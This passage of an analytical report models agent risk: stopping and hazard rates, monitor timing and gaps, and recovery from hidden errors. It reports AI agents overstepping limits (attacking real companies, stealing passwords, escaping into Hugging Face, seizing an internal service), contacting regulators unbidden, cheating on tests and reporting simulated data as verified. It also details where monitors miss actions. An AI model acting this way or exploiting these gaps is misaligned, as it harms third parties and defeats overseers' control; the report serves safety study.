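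These percentages are not values of $1-g$, because the models had to judge each task before starting it, and an agent that missed the problem could still stop when its first tool call failed. Going ahead with a task also does not always mean persisting at it. In 91 of 100 wrongly completed tasks that the researchers checked, the model had answered without using any of the required tools, possibly from memory. For every model, the number of wrongly completed tasks equals the number of wrong continuations, so most wrong continuations may have been answers of this kind.

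More work can even make an agent less likely to stop. *HopRefusalBench* (Xie, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 889 unanswerable questions, each with a defect hidden in a chain of otherwise reasonable steps. Each model answered every question once without searching and once with up to eight Wikipedia searches. The best model declined to answer for the right reason in 42.9% of cases, and nine of the ten did worse with searching than without it. When they could search, models reversed between 20% and 67% of the correct refusals they had given without it, and corrected only 4 to 17% of their other responses. Some of these changes could be random, because each model had only one attempt per question in each mode, but that would not explain why nearly all the models got worse.

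The models also failed in different ways. GPT-5.4 gave an unfounded answer to 73% of the questions and almost never used up its searches without answering. Qwen3.6-27B used up its searches without answering in 55% of runs. In Bouke's model, a run that uses up its attempts is what statisticians call censored, not a fifth kind of ending. We know only that none of the endings came within the budget. A benchmark that counts such a run as an ordinary failure loses this information.

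### Stopping in real incidents

Of the 22 incidents that Bouke reviewed, 13 involved agents that kept going when they could have stopped or asked for help. Google's Gemini, by contrast, stopped in all three of its intrusions once it recognised that the target was real. Asking for help isn't always a safe way to stop. In one of Anthropic's tests, a Claude model contacted regulators and the media, which Bouke counts as an out-of-scope effect because the operator had not authorised it.

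Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes two models reacting very differently to similar evidence. In all four runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company, it recognised that the system was real but never stopped for that reason. A newer research model broke into another company's systems after its own target had shut down, then ended the attack when it realised the systems were real. Anthropic cautiously took this as a sign that more advanced models respond better.

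Anthropic's later assessment makes that stop look more like luck. When Anthropic restarted the research model from the moment it had recognised the company, and let it take up to ten actions, the model backed off in only 5.5% of attempts. Two other recent models were restarted from the same point. Mythos 5.1 backed off in about 14% of attempts and Opus 5 in none. The original stop also came after the break-in, so it limited the damage but did not prevent an out-of-scope effect.

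An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to stop before it had attacked anyone. It had accidentally cut off its target by giving it the same network address as another machine, which made the task impossible. Its abort command failed because of a configuration error in the harness. The model tried to give up seven more times, and between attempts it broke into a third party's system, collected passwords and read someone's personal information. The run ended only when the model had used up its token budget. Bouke separates the chance that an agent tries to stop from the rate $g$ at which it actually stops. In this run, $g$ was zero even though the chance of trying to stop was clearly above zero.

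### Whether the rates stay constant

Bouke's formula for $F(K)$ assumes that an agent is as likely to stop, or to cross a limit, on its fiftieth attempt as on its first. If the research model had an independent 5.5% chance of backing off in every ten actions, it would have a 43% chance of backing off within 100 actions and a 90% chance within 400. But it might never stop if the reasoning that kept it going once would keep it going every time. Anthropic does not know which case is closer to the truth.

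In another experiment, Anthropic gave the research model a working exit command and promised not to penalise it for using it. The model quit within four turns every time it was restarted from the point where it found its target gone. It quit within ten turns in only 40% of attempts when restarted from a later point, after it had begun to debate whether the internet it could reach was real. Its readiness to stop depended on what had already happened in the run, although the two points differed in more than timing.

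In *ImpossibleBench*, agents cheated in an average of 33% of tasks across models when allowed one submission, and 38% when allowed several. If each submission carried an independent 33% chance of cheating, an agent making ten submissions would cheat in 98% of tasks. The actual increase is small either because most cheating happens at the first submission, or because some combinations of model and task nearly always lead to cheating and others almost never do. In both cases, extrapolating from one submission to ten would badly overstate the risk.

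Agents may stop too late. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded runs by five models, then replayed the beginning of each run and asked the model how much more budget it needed, or whether it could no longer succeed. In runs that eventually failed, the models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and recognised failure only in the last fifth.

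Late stops prevent less harm than early ones. On an impossible task with $e = 0.001$, $d = 0.005$ and a budget of 100 attempts, an agent with a constant stopping rate of $g = 0.05$ has a 1.8% chance of causing an out-of-scope effect. If it never stops during the first 80 attempts and then stops at a rate of 0.25, the average of $g$ over the budget is the same, but the risk is 6.6%. In the study by Lin and colleagues, ending runs as soon as the model labelled them impossible would have saved 28 to 64% of the tokens used on failed runs, but would have lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

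### Telling an agent its budget

An agent that knows its budget might give up sooner, or take more risks as its last attempt approaches. Its hazard rates would then depend on the number of attempts left, so a company could not use rates measured under one budget to predict the risk under another.

In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues (2026) tested whether small open models repaired more faulty programs when told their token limit. In the main comparison, a limit that allowed roughly two attempts reduced the share of solved tasks from 73.5% to 53.5%. Telling the agent about the limit raised this to 57.9%, but giving it an irrelevant sentence of similar length instead raised it to 60.7%. Compared with the irrelevant sentence, telling the agent about the limit changed success by −2.8 percentage points (95% interval −6.2 to 0.7).

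For these agents, the limit itself mattered far more than knowing about it. But the tasks were short and solvable, and Nabi and colleagues did not measure out-of-scope effects. Whether a known deadline makes an agent reckless on an impossible task remains untested.

### Several agents at once

If $N$ agents work independently, each with risk $F$, the chance that at least one causes an out-of-scope effect is

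$$1 - (1 - F)^N.$$

In the invented case, each agent's risk stays below 1% with 11 attempts, but the chance of at least one out-of-scope effect among 100 such agents is 61%. If each agent made only one attempt, that chance would still be 9.5%.

Agents that are kept apart may still not be independent, because they may run on the same AI model, face the same difficult task or share a badly configured sandbox. Without independence, we know only that the chance that at least one agent crosses a limit is between $F$ and $NF$, or 1 if $NF$ is larger. For the 100 agents, the range is 0.95% to 95%. The chance is lowest if either all the agents cross a limit or none does, and highest if no more than one ever does. The expected number of agents that cross a limit is 0.95 in both cases, because at the low end any incident involves all 100 agents.

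A group of agents also has a different risk from one agent with a larger budget. One agent with 1,100 attempts has a risk of only 3.3%, because its run usually ends harmlessly long before the last attempt. When one of 100 agents finishes or gives up, the other 99 keep running. The two risks would match only if all the agents had the same constant rates and the first ending of any kind stopped the whole group.

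Bouke proposes testing whether agents that share what they learn are closer to a single agent with a larger budget, since shared findings can change the rates themselves. A correct solution posted by one agent raises $s$ for the rest, while a stolen password raises $b$. If such a discovery raised $e$ tenfold at the start of the others' work, each agent's risk over 11 attempts would rise from 0.95% to 9.1%. Messages can also change $a$, as they did in the attack on Hugging Face. The proposed test compares groups that make the same total number of attempts with and without sharing, to see whether sharing raises the risk beyond what the extra attempts explain.

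## Detecting a dangerous action before it does harm

In Bouke's model of competing endings, a run ends as soon as the monitor reacts. In practice, an agent often keeps working between the alarm and the stop, so it can still do harm after the monitor has correctly detected a dangerous action.

### The race between harm and response

Suppose an agent posts a company's password on a public website. A stranger may find and use it at any moment, so the company has to notice the mistake and change the password before that happens. Let $T_H$ be the time until the harm, $T_D$ the time until detection, and $m$ the time from detection to an effective response. (Here $m$ is not the number of dangerous opportunities per hour.) The company prevents the harm if $T_D + m < T_H$.

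*Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) gives the chance of this when harm comes at a constant rate $\alpha$ and detection at a constant rate $\gamma$, independently of each other. Detection comes in a short interval $dt$ around time $t$ with probability $\gamma e^{-\gamma t}dt$. The harm must then hold off until $t+m$, which has probability $e^{-\alpha(t+m)}$. Adding this up over all possible detection times gives

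$$P(\text{prevent}) = \int_0^\infty \gamma e^{-\gamma t}\,e^{-\alpha(t+m)}\,dt = e^{-\alpha m}\cdot\frac{\gamma}{\alpha+\gamma}.$$

The fraction is the probability that detection comes before the harm. The exponential factor is the probability that, after detection, the response is completed before the harm occurs.

In an invented case, the stranger takes 60 minutes on average, detection takes 10 minutes on average, and changing the password always takes 30. Detection comes first with probability 6/7, or 86%, and the password then goes unused for another 30 minutes with probability $e^{-0.5}$, or 61%. The product is 52%. Other combinations give these chances of prevention:

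| Mean detection time | No response delay | 5-minute response | 30-minute response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant | 100% | 92% | 61% |
| 10 minutes | 86% | 79% | 52% |
| 30 minutes | 67% | 61% | 40% |

Instant detection raises the chance only from 52% to 61%, because the password still works for 30 minutes after the alarm. With this response delay, the chance cannot exceed $e^{-\alpha m}$, however good the monitoring is. Cutting the delay to five minutes instead raises the chance to 79%. The limit is much lower when harm is fast. If an agent needs four seconds on average to delete a set of database tables and the response takes 30 seconds, even instant detection saves the tables only about once in 1,800 cases.

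The chance of prevention also depends on how the time to harm varies. If the stranger always took exactly 60 minutes, any detection in the first 30 would be early enough, and the chance would be 95%. A company that knew only the averages could not tell whether its own chance was nearer 52% or 95%.

If response times vary, the average of $e^{-\alpha m}$ over all alarms replaces the single value. An alarm that nobody acts on has an infinite response time, so it contributes zero to this average. If staff act on only half of the alarms, the 52% falls to 26%, just as it would if the monitor had detected only half of the mistakes. An alarm without an effective response is therefore equivalent to no detection, as in the earlier formula $q = 1 - dc$ when $c$ is zero.

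### Making the agent wait

If the agent has to wait for the monitor's approval before executing each command, a dangerous command cannot do harm before the monitor has judged it. The chance of prevention is then the share of dangerous commands that the monitor recognises. However, in tests for *SafetyDrift* (2026), a language model took 0.59 seconds to judge each step, which would add 98 minutes to a run of 10,000 steps. *Cadence* (2026) describes monitoring that avoids this delay by inspecting a coding agent's run while the agent continues, but harm can then occur before the monitor detects the danger.

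Auto mode, a feature of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, makes the agent wait while a language model checks any command that could do serious damage. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the model first gives a quick yes-or-no verdict on each of these commands, then reasons at length about the ones it flagged. The model sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, which might mislead it.

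| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | Dangerous actions missed (52 real cases) | Data theft missed (1,000 artificial cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick verdict only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, it treated a request to tidy up a code change as permission to overwrite the project's history.

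At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent that makes 1,000 harmless tool calls would trigger about four false alarms on average. If each one ended the run, only 2% of runs would finish. Auto mode instead refuses the command and lets the agent try another way. After three refusals in a row or 20 in total, it hands over to a human, or ends the run if the agent is working without a user interface. False alarms alone would use up the 20 refusals after about 5,000 calls.

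An agent may also retry a dangerous action after the monitor blocks it. If the monitor missed each attempt independently with a probability of 17%, at least one of three attempts would get through 43% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because a monitor that catches one attempt tends to catch similar ones, and a monitor that misses one tends to miss the others.

Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *The Agent Knew*, found that intervening once often only postponed an unauthorised action. Their monitor reads a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text, just before the model writes a command. It uses about a billionth of the computing needed to monitor the agent's written reasoning, but it requires access to the model's internals. It flagged 84 to 98% of unauthorised actions, and 7 to 14% of the same actions when they were authorised. When the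 researchers restarted the model Gemma-4 just before an unauthorised action, the model took the action in 70% of runs. Checking every action and sending repeated alarms to an approver cut this to 9%, with no loss of authorised work.

The approver in that experiment was a program that applied the permission rules correctly, but people are less reliable. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding project and one request for approval showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's block rate stayed level.

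Human approval therefore becomes a weaker safeguard as a run gets longer. The number of dangerous commands that get through rises by only about 14%, however, because the testers approved most of them from the start. The testers had no project of their own at risk and may have been less careful than real users. But real users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests, though most of those are presumably harmless.

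A monitor can block only the actions it checks. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a stress test in which auto mode missed 115 of 142 dangerous actions, or 81%. The published counts imply that 51 of the 115 never reached the classifier. For example, auto mode lets an agent edit files inside a project without a check, because users can review those edits later. The test is weaker evidence than Anthropic's real cases because another language model labelled the actions, with some human checking, and the scenarios deliberately varied how clearly the user had specified the job. Still, the difference between the 17% miss rate in Anthropic's cases and the 81% in this test suggests that a single miss rate cannot describe how well even one monitor performs.

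### Judging single steps or whole runs

Some actions are dangerous only in context. Many jobs involve reading customer files and sending emails to outside addresses, but an agent that does one after the other may leak a file. A step-level monitor (also called an action-level monitor) evaluates each proposed action using the history so far. A trajectory-level monitor checks a run as a whole for signs of danger, and developers usually train it on verdicts about completed runs.

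*StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared both kinds on 4,033 recorded runs. For each unsafe run, it marked the last step at which stopping the agent would still have prevented the harm, and it credited a monitor only if the alarm came by that step. *PASTABench* (2026) similarly uses a window that opens at the first clear warning sign and closes just before the harm occurs or becomes unavoidable.

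| Monitor | Type | Unsafe runs not flagged in time | Safe runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldAgent | Trajectory-level | 4.7% | 65.3% |
| AgentDoG | Trajectory-level | 8.2% | 58.7% |
| StepGuard | Step-level | 32.7% | 21.5% |
| StepSafe-8B | Step-level | 21.7% | 25.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | General model judging steps | 18.0% | 17.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | General model judging steps | 22.2% | 11.5% |

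The trajectory-level monitors rarely missed an unsafe run, but they flagged most of the safe ones too. Early alarms alone don't show that a monitor can recognize danger, since one that raised an alarm at the first step of every run would never be late. Gu and colleagues trained StepSafe to wait until the danger was visible. In 29% of the unsafe runs they used to study timing, it first intervened at the last step at which harm could be prevented. Only the large commercial models did this more often. Waiting that long lets the agent do the most useful work before it is stopped, but leaves no time for a slow response.

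A monitor can score well on accuracy and still raise its alarms too late. In *StepShield*, Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) tested monitors of coding agents on 108 unsafe runs and 108 matching safe ones. They knew the step at which each unsafe run went wrong, so they could check whether an alarm came before or after it. GPT-4.1-mini, which judged each step before the agent executed it, flagged 95.4% of the unsafe runs and 5.6% of the safe ones. In 89% of the unsafe runs it flagged, the alarm came within three steps of the first dangerous step, and the median delay was zero steps.

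A set of 847 text-matching rules also flagged 86% of the unsafe runs, a good result by the usual measure, but it flagged 78% of the safe runs too. In unsafe runs, it raised the alarm an average of five steps before anything had gone wrong, and its timing was no better than chance. Such a monitor may stop an unsafe run by accident, but a responder can't use its alarms to work out which action to undo.

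Even the language model did worse on less obvious violations. Its alarm came within three steps in every detected case of destructive action, but in only 78% of cases of data theft and 72% of cases where the agent gave itself extra permissions. These runs averaged 13 steps, and language models wrote them to resemble known incidents, so the results may not hold for an agent that works for days.

False alarms make up a larger share of all alarms when unsafe runs are rarer. If 8.1% of runs are unsafe, as in the larger collection that Felicia and colleagues assembled, about 60% of the language model monitor's alarms are correct. If only one run in 1,000 is unsafe, the same monitor produces about 59 false alarms for every correct one. Staff may then start to ignore its alarms, which makes the response time in the race infinite.

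Monitors may also do badly on runs unlike those they were trained on. *BraveGuard* (2026) tested existing safety monitors on long runs in which an agent operated a computer. Their average accuracy was 39%, compared with 82% for monitors trained on realistic runs of this kind.

### Predicting danger ahead

If a warning comes $w$ minutes before the dangerous action, the response can start early and needs only $m - w$ more minutes once the action occurs. In the password case, a 10-minute warning would raise the chance of prevention to $e^{-20/60}$, or 72%, and a 30-minute warning would make prevention certain.

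*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that uses recorded runs of an agent to predict danger. An expert chooses a few yes-or-no questions that matter for safety, such as whether the stove is on and whether a household robot is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a state. The program counts how often the recorded runs went from one state to another and uses these counts to build a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. While the agent works, the monitor calculates the probability that the agent will never reach an unsafe state, and intervenes if this falls below a threshold $\theta$.

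Suppose that a robot with the stove on either turns it off, with probability 80%, or leaves the kitchen. Once outside, it returns in time with probability 70% and otherwise causes a fire. If $u$ is the chance of staying safe from inside the kitchen and $v$ the chance from outside, then

$$u = 0.8 + 0.2v, \qquad v = 0.7u,$$

which gives $u = 93\%$ and $v = 65\%$. A monitor with $\theta = 0.9$ intervenes when the robot leaves the kitchen. With $\theta = 0.95$ it intervenes as soon as the stove is on, and with $\theta = 0.5$ it does nothing until the fire.

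The researchers first tested ProbGuard in a driving simulator whose software does not use a language model. The monitor warned before every violation or collision in seven scenarios. At a threshold of $\theta = 0.3$, it raised no false alarms, and its average warning times ranged from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds. Three of the seven averages were under a second, and the shortest was too short to help because the monitor needed 0.1 seconds for its own calculation. Raising the threshold to 0.5 produced a false-alarm rate of 75%. At 0.7, the longest warning time rose to 38.66 seconds, but the monitor gave false alarms in all the safe scenarios.

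Another test of the monitor used simulated household tasks, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent. The monitor either stopped the run or added a warning to the agent's instructions so that the agent could change its plan.

| Response to an alarm | Threshold $\theta$ | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks | Unsafe runs per 100 completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.6% | 59.4% | 68 |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% | 60 |
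| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% | 52 |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% | 26 |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% | 25 |
| Warn the agent | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% | 29 |

Stopping the agent at the strictest threshold made individual runs safest, but the agent completed only a tenth of its tasks. Warning the agent instead was nearly as safe per completed task and let it complete more than four times as many. A company that repeats a job until it succeeds should care more about the risk per completed task (the last column) than the risk per run.

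The Markov assumption is a serious limitation for long runs, because the chosen facts may place an agent that has forgotten a constraint in the same state as one that remembers it. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues also used only 30 recorded runs per task, but the method's statistical guarantee would need between 530 and 100,000 for the household tasks.

*SafetyDrift* reports better results for another monitor based on a Markov chain. The monitor detected 94.7% of violations, with a false alarm rate of 11.8%, and gave an average of 3.7 steps' warning. If each step took ten seconds, that would be 37 seconds, enough time for a program to stop the agent but probably not for a person to do so. The percentages and their error margins are consistent with a test of only 38 unsafe and 34 safe runs.

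A language model did much worse in the same test, detecting 52.6% of violations with 38.2% false alarms. Showing it the last few steps raised both figures, to 57.9% and 47.1%, so the extra context mainly made it flag more often. The language model in *StepShield* did far better. The difference may come from the model, its instructions or the runs, and a company cannot know how well a monitor will work without testing it on its own agents.

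Early prediction may be difficult even with access to a model's internals. Fayyazi and colleagues measured how often their method gave a higher risk score to a case that led to a violation than to one that did not. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The method was right 94% of the time just before the action, but only 58% of the time just after the agent had read the fact that made the action unauthorised. This kind of prediction is therefore most useful where a program can block the action immediately.

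### The alarms before the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI had several warnings before its agents broke into Hugging Face. In May, agents had built an earlier version of their message board in the same internal software service they used in July.

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | A team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access | The activity continued |
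| June 27 | A security tool reported a scan of the internal network | Staff traced it to ExploitGym and the message board, but advised that the evaluation need not stop |
| July 5 | An alert followed the failure of the software service | Staff found that agents had taken control of the service, rebuilt it and blocked the known weaknesses |
| July 19 | A security tool reported unusual requests to OpenAI's cloud systems | OpenAI stopped the running ExploitGym evaluations and began disabling the test |

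The June 27 alert came two weeks before agents first ran a command on a Hugging Face server, on July 11. The staff who investigated the alert correctly identified its source, but the evaluation continued. In the race model, the response time was infinite, so the alert counts as no detection.

The response on July 5 was only partial. Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7. Early on July 8, less than two days after the rebuilt service came online, agents used it to reach the internet again. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand why the message board mattered. The next alert in its account came on July 19, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended.

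OpenAI already had monitors that read its agents' written reasoning, but it used them mainly on internal coding work and not on these evaluations. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That seems plausible, but the estimate is based on a system that OpenAI expanded after the incident. It also covers only detection, and the staff who handled the June 27 alert had much more than a day to respond.

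OpenAI's new rules therefore also cover how staff respond to alerts. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something. If the alert is severe and the staff notified cannot rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also developing a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds.

If both steps take the full 30 minutes, the response time is an hour. That would have been fast enough at Hugging Face, where the agents took about half a day to get from running commands on one server to administrator-level access across several systems. In the password case, the chance of prevention would be at most 37%, and an hour would be too slow to stop a deletion that takes four seconds.

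## Recovery from hidden errors and the interval between reviews

A hidden error, such as the wrong server address in the earlier examples, can persist for hours. The risk from such errors depends on how often they arise, how quickly they cause harm, and how soon the agent, a monitor or a person corrects them.

### A model with three states

Wang and colleagues describe this process with a Markov chain that has three states. A run is sound while it contains no error, contaminated while it contains an error that nobody has corrected, and failed once the consequences are irreversible. At each step, a sound run becomes contaminated with probability $q$. A contaminated run recovers with probability $r$, fails with probability $b$, and otherwise stays contaminated. (The letters $q$ and $b$ had other meanings in earlier formulas.)

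Let $M_s$ be the average number of steps until failure for a sound run, and $M_c$ the average for a contaminated one. A sound run takes $1/q$ steps on average to become contaminated. It then stays contaminated for $1/(b+r)$ steps on average and returns to the sound state with probability $r/(b+r)$, so

$$M_s = \frac{1}{q} + M_c, \qquad M_c = \frac{1}{b+r} + \frac{r}{b+r}\,M_s.$$

Substituting the second equation into the first and solving for $M_s$ gives

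$$M_s = \frac{b+r}{bq} + \frac{1}{b}.$$

The table uses Wang and colleagues' illustrative values, $q = 0.03$ and $b = 0.05$.

| Recovery probability $r$ | Average steps to failure | Chance of 100 steps without failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53 | 11% |
| 0.1 | 120 | 44% |
| 0.25 | 220 | 64% |
| 0.5 | 387 | 77% |

The term $1/b$ is the average total number of contaminated steps before a run fails. It is 20 in every row because each contaminated step has the same 5% chance of failure. Recovery breaks those 20 steps into shorter stretches and adds sound steps between them.

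Wang and colleagues conclude that long-run survival depends mainly on the recovery rate. This is reasonable for agents that rarely recover, since raising $r$ from 0 to 0.1 more than doubles the average time to failure. But preventing errors can be just as valuable. Starting from $r = 0.1$, doubling the recovery rate raises the average time to failure from 120 steps to 187, while halving the rate of new errors raises it to 220.

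### Where the errors began in 95 failed runs

To find out how errors persist in practice, Wang and colleagues had Anthropic's language model Claude annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In the 88 runs where teams of agents were answering research questions, the error that caused the failure entered at a median of 18% of the way through.

| Finding | Number of runs |
|---|---|
| The record contained evidence against the error before the failure | 68 of 95 (72%) |
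| An agent acted on this evidence | 7 |
| An agent, tool or checker flagged a deviation | 29 (31%) |
| A response completely removed the error | 0 |
| Restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough | 35 |

In 41 runs, an agent received the contrary evidence but no agent mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. One agent noted that its distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. When agents changed their plans, they usually chose a different next action but kept the mistaken belief, so the same problem came back in another form.

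These figures can't be used to estimate $r$, because every run in the sample had failed. For each run, the annotator recorded the earliest error whose consequences reached the final failure. This method leaves out any error the agents had fully repaired, so it almost guarantees the complete absence of successful responses. If $r$ were 0.5 and $b$ were 0.05, agents would repair ten of every eleven errors, but the last error in each failed run would still be one they hadn't repaired.

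The agents did repair some errors. Human annotators had earlier marked a decisive mistake in each of the 88 runs, and in 11 of them Claude placed the origin of the failure later in the run. In most of these 11, the marked mistake was real but the agents had fixed it afterwards. About 16 of the 95 runs ended when a content filter stopped the coordinating agent and the harness printed an answer that no agent had written, so those agents had no further chance to recover.

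Wang and colleagues have not yet had people check the annotations. The origin Claude identified for the error was within one step of the human label in 59% of the 88 runs. The two need not coincide, because an early error can lead to a later mistake that people consider decisive. The finding that 72% of runs contained contrary evidence is more informative than the lack of recoveries, but without successful runs for comparison, we don't know whether ignoring such evidence distinguishes failed runs from successful ones.

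In 56 runs, restoring the agent would not have helped because the fault lay in its plan, instructions or stopping rule. The restored agent would have had the same fault and probably repeated the mistake. Even in the 35 runs where restoring would have been enough, someone would first have had to notice the error and work out when it began.

### Effects that a rollback cannot reverse

Restoring an agent means returning its context and files to a saved copy, or checkpoint. This doesn't recall a sent email or reverse a payment that has reached another bank, and it recovers a deleted customer record only if the checkpoint or a backup includes the customer database. When restoring can't reverse an effect, the company needs a compensating action, such as a refund or a correction. This may fail, and a correction can't undo the disclosure of a confidential message.

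An agent can therefore return to a sound state after it has done harm. The three-state model estimates accident risk correctly only if $b$ includes every irreversible effect that occurs while the run is contaminated, even when the agent later corrects its mistake.

Restoring an agent can also cause new harm. An agent restored to a checkpoint from before a payment has no memory of paying and may pay again. Wang and colleagues cite a study of five agent frameworks that demonstrated double payments and unauthorised forwarding of emails after rollbacks. Conventional software avoids duplicates by attaching an idempotency key, a label that lets the server detect a repeated request. But an agent may word the second request slightly differently, and a key calculated from its text would then not match the first.

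Two benchmarks cited by Wang and colleagues show how common duplicates can be. In UndoBench, simply retrying after a lost confirmation duplicated an external effect in 53% of trials. In LIMBO, attaching a key to every write lowered the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%.

A company can also hold outgoing emails and payments in an outbox until a check has approved them, so that any error the check finds can still be reversed. If an outbox prevented nine out of ten irreversible effects, $b$ would fall from 0.05 to 0.005. With $r = 0.1$, the average time to failure would then rise from 120 steps to 900, a much larger increase than raising $r$ to 0.5 would give. The outbox works only for actions that can wait, and its benefit depends on the check recognising the error.

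### Fitting a Markov chain to logs

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) introduces a program that estimates such chains from an agent's logs. It first describes each step by features such as the tool used and any error code, then groups similar steps into states such as planning, calling a tool and retrying. Next, it counts the moves between states, as ProbGuard does, along with those to success and to failure. With $m$ states, $c_{ij}$ moves from state $i$ to state $j$, and $c_i$ moves out of state $i$ in total, the estimated probability is

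$$\hat p_{ij} = \frac{c_{ij} + 1}{c_i + m + 2}.$$

Adding one to each count keeps the estimated probability of a move above zero even if the move never occurred in the logs. This has a large effect when failures are rare. Suppose that 100 contaminated steps include ten recoveries and no failures. Adding one to each of the three possible outcomes gives $b = 1/103$ and, with $q = 0.03$, an average of 503 steps to failure. Adding a half instead gives 936 steps, nearly twice as many, even though the choice of constant has nothing to do with the agent.

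Logs don't mark hidden errors, which is a more basic difficulty. The states in *Measuring the Unmeasurable* are visible activities, such as planning or calling a tool, that can occur in both sound and contaminated runs. To estimate $q$, $r$ and $b$, someone has to label the contaminated steps afterwards or fit a hidden Markov model, which infers unseen states from visible ones.

The Markov assumption, that only the current state matters, fails if some errors are harder to notice than others. For example, half of all errors might have a recovery probability of 0.2 per step, while nobody ever notices the other half. The average recovery probability is still 0.1, but the average time to failure falls from 120 steps to 76, because every error in the unnoticed half eventually leads to failure. The assumption also fails if mistakes lead to further mistakes, or if an agent becomes less likely to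 question a belief the longer it has held it.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* checks the assumption with two tests. The memory test compares the chain with a version that also uses the previous state, and rejects the simple chain if the extra state improves predictions enough to justify the additional parameters. The timing test compares how long successful runs took with how long the chain predicts they should take. In 15 sets of artificial runs with a two-step memory, the memory test rejected the simple chain every time, while the timing test found no problem. However, the memory test adds only one earlier state, so it may miss the effect of a constraint that the agent lost 50 steps earlier.

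If either test fails, the paper recommends splitting the logs into more similar groups, adding features to the states or using a richer model, such as a semi-Markov model, in which the chance of leaving a state can depend on how long the run has been in it. When the program fitted chains to 200 artificial runs of each of seven agent designs, the chains' predictions of cumulative success were within 5.3 percentage points of the results in another 200 runs. But the artificial runs were themselves generated by Markov chains, so this result shows that the program can recover a chain and doesn't establish that real agents behave like one.

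### What MTTR-A measured

*MTTR-A* (Or, 2025) adapts mean time to recovery, a measure engineers often report for systems, to groups of agents and tests it in 200 runs of a simulated workflow. A program searched news articles and declared a fault when the best match was too poor, or occasionally at random. It then chose one of four kinds of recovery. The median recovery time was 6.21 seconds overall, and by kind of recovery it ranged from 4.46 seconds for retrying a tool to 12.22 seconds for human approval. These times depend on delays built into the simulation, so they don't show how fast recovery would be with real agents or people.

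Or's definition measures recovery time from the moment the system detects the fault. If a wrong server address sat undetected in a file for three hours and then took six seconds to correct, the recovery time would be six seconds. The measure therefore leaves out the time an error stays hidden, when a contaminated run can do the most damage.

The workflow spent about 48% of its time recovering from faults, since faults came after an average of 6.73 seconds of normal operation and recovery took 6.21 seconds. The figure of about 8% that Or reports contradicts the paper's own formula. It is one minus the ratio of recovery time to normal operating time, and Or defines this quantity as a lower limit on the share of time in normal operation, not in recovery.

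### How often to review a run

Suppose that someone reviews an agent's work every $T$ hours and corrects every error that has arisen. Each review costs $C$, hidden errors arise at a rate of $\lambda$ per hour, and an error costs $L$ for every hour that it remains. An error is about equally likely to arise at any moment between two reviews, so it remains for $T/2$ hours on average. If errors are rare enough that two seldom arise between reviews, the total cost per hour is

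$$K(T) = \frac{C}{T} + \frac{\lambda L T}{2}.$$

The cost is lowest where its derivative, $-C/T^2 + \lambda L/2$, equals zero. This gives the best interval:

$$T^* = \sqrt{\frac{2C}{\lambda L}}.$$

In a hypothetical example, a review costs \$25, an hour with a hidden error costs \$100, and an error arises every 50 hours on average, so $\lambda = 0.02$. The best interval between reviews is then five hours.

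| Hours between reviews | Reviews, per hour | Hidden errors, per hour | Total per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | \$25.00 | \$1.00 | \$26.00 |
| 2.5 | \$10.00 | \$2.50 | \$12.50 |
| 5 | \$5.00 | \$5.00 | \$10.00 |
| 10 | \$2.50 | \$10.00 | \$12.50 |

An interval half or twice as long as the best one costs only 25% more, so a company can use rough estimates. The best interval is inversely proportional to the square root of the error rate, so it halves if errors become four times as frequent. If the time needed to read the log is proportional to the length of the interval, reading costs the same per hour at any interval and doesn't affect which one is best.

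Reviewers also miss errors. If each review finds an existing error with probability $p$, the error remains for $T(1/p - 1/2)$ hours on average. At $p = 0.5$, the best interval in the example falls from 5 hours to 2.9 and the total cost rises from \$10 an hour to about \$17. Less reliable reviews should therefore be more frequent, provided that a review is just as likely to find an error that earlier reviews missed.

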